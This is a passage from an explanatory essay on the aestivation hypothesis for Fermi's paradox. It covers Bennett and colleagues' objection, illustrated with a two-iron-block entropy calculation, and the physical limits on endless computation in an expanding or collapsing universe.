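By this argument, a civilisation willing to wait has little reason to compete for energy now, but a strong reason to claim matter early, before rivals or the expansion of the universe put it out of reach. Stars would waste little of that matter in the meantime.

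### Two blocks of iron

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a civilisation can erase bits now without giving up any later gain. The universe is full of matter whose entropy is well below its maximum, and this matter can absorb one erased bit for each bit of spare capacity, whatever the temperature of space. Sandberg and colleagues assume instead that the entropy from each erasure must go into the background radiation of space.

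For example, take two one-kilogram blocks of iron, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 200, each needing about 450 joules to warm by one degree. If heat flows from the hot block to the cold one through an ideal engine, and the engine's work goes into erasing bits, the heat from the erasures also ends up in the cold block. Both finish at 300 kelvin. The entropy they can absorb along the way is

450 × ln(300² / (400 × 200)) ≈ 53 joules per kelvin

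which is enough to erase 5.5 × 10^24 bits. The temperature of space doesn't appear in this calculation, so waiting wouldn't improve the result. And because no energy has left the blocks, their owner can still wait and use them again when space is colder.

Releasing that remaining heat too soon would be a mistake. Bennett and colleagues' formula assumes that the iron always takes the same energy to warm by one degree. By that formula, an ideal engine running between the 300-kelvin blocks and today's background would erase about 10^28 bits. The blocks would then be as cold as space, and continuing to run the engine in small steps as space cooled further would add almost nothing. If the owner instead waited until space reached its minimum temperature, the same heat would erase about 10^58 bits.

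According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilisation therefore has no reason to postpone erasures unless it controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent that matter from wasting energy, and has used up all the differences within it, so that everything is at the same temperature. Even then, it could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it to absorb more entropy, as long as it could find more matter for the walls. They conclude that the cooling of space gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of everything, including matter that would otherwise be useless.

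This is a convincing reply to the claim that aliens would be inactive now. Stars are giving off usable energy, and a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would use it instead of wasting it. But waiting later would still bring a large gain. In the iron example, nearly all the computation still comes at the end, and Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting is worthwhile once both conditions hold.

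The critics are less sure that it would be worthwhile in the real universe. Their model treats the background radiation as an unlimited cold reservoir, but a finite region contains finitely many photons, which they say could undermine both their argument and the one they criticise. Sandberg and colleagues had acknowledged that an ordered store of something other than energy could be used to erase information, but thought that making one would take work unless a civilisation found it ready-made. Sandberg confirmed to the critics that they had summarised his argument fairly.

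### What an endless calculation would still need

Even the most patient of these civilisations eventually runs out of energy, because every erasure uses at least a fixed amount. A reversible computer could avoid this only if its error rate kept falling towards zero. Suppose it makes one error in every billion billion operations and erases one bit to correct it. With Krauss and Starkman's figure for the available energy, it could then perform about 10^138 operations. Rarer errors would raise that number, but any constant error rate above zero leaves it finite.

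An endless calculation could tolerate only a finite number of errors in total. If a machine averaged one error in its first trillion years, half an error in the next and a quarter in the one after that, the averages would never add up to more than two. If they were 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would grow without limit. So the error rate has to approach zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. But once space stopped cooling, the thermal noise around the machine would stop falling. Its builders could keep making each bit heavier to suppress tunnelling, but with a fixed supply of matter they would have fewer bits each time.

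Memory would still be finite. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster's matter could hold about 10^69 bits. A computer with that much memory could pass through 2^(10^69) different states, but without new input it would eventually repeat itself. Krauss and Starkman do not count endlessly reshuffling the same data as life.

If dark energy kept thinning out, there would be no minimum temperature. The DESI results leave that possibility open, and according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the universe's fate depends on properties of dark energy and dark matter that observations have not yet determined. Dyson's creature would also need matter that never decayed and a way to wake itself without fail.

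A collapsing universe might allow endless computation in a different way. *The Beginning and the End* describes the omega-point theory, in which a universe that ends after a finite time provides unlimited energy, memory and steps of computation. Thought would have to speed up without limit as the end approached. Dyson had also considered a collapsing universe, but thought radiation would kill everyone in it.

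The remaining possibilities rely on physics that nobody has established. Freese and Kinney suggest bringing in energy through wormholes, or making a new universe in a laboratory and moving into it. The wormhole would have to stay open and lead to a place with energy to spare, and people or information would need a way to get into the new universe. Krauss and Starkman call such ideas vastly more speculative than the rest of their discussion. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* (Vaas, 2006) suggests that the end of our universe might not matter if there is some kind of eternal recurrence. But Freese and Kinney say that if a universe expands and contracts in cycles, life in the next cycle might have no memory of this one.
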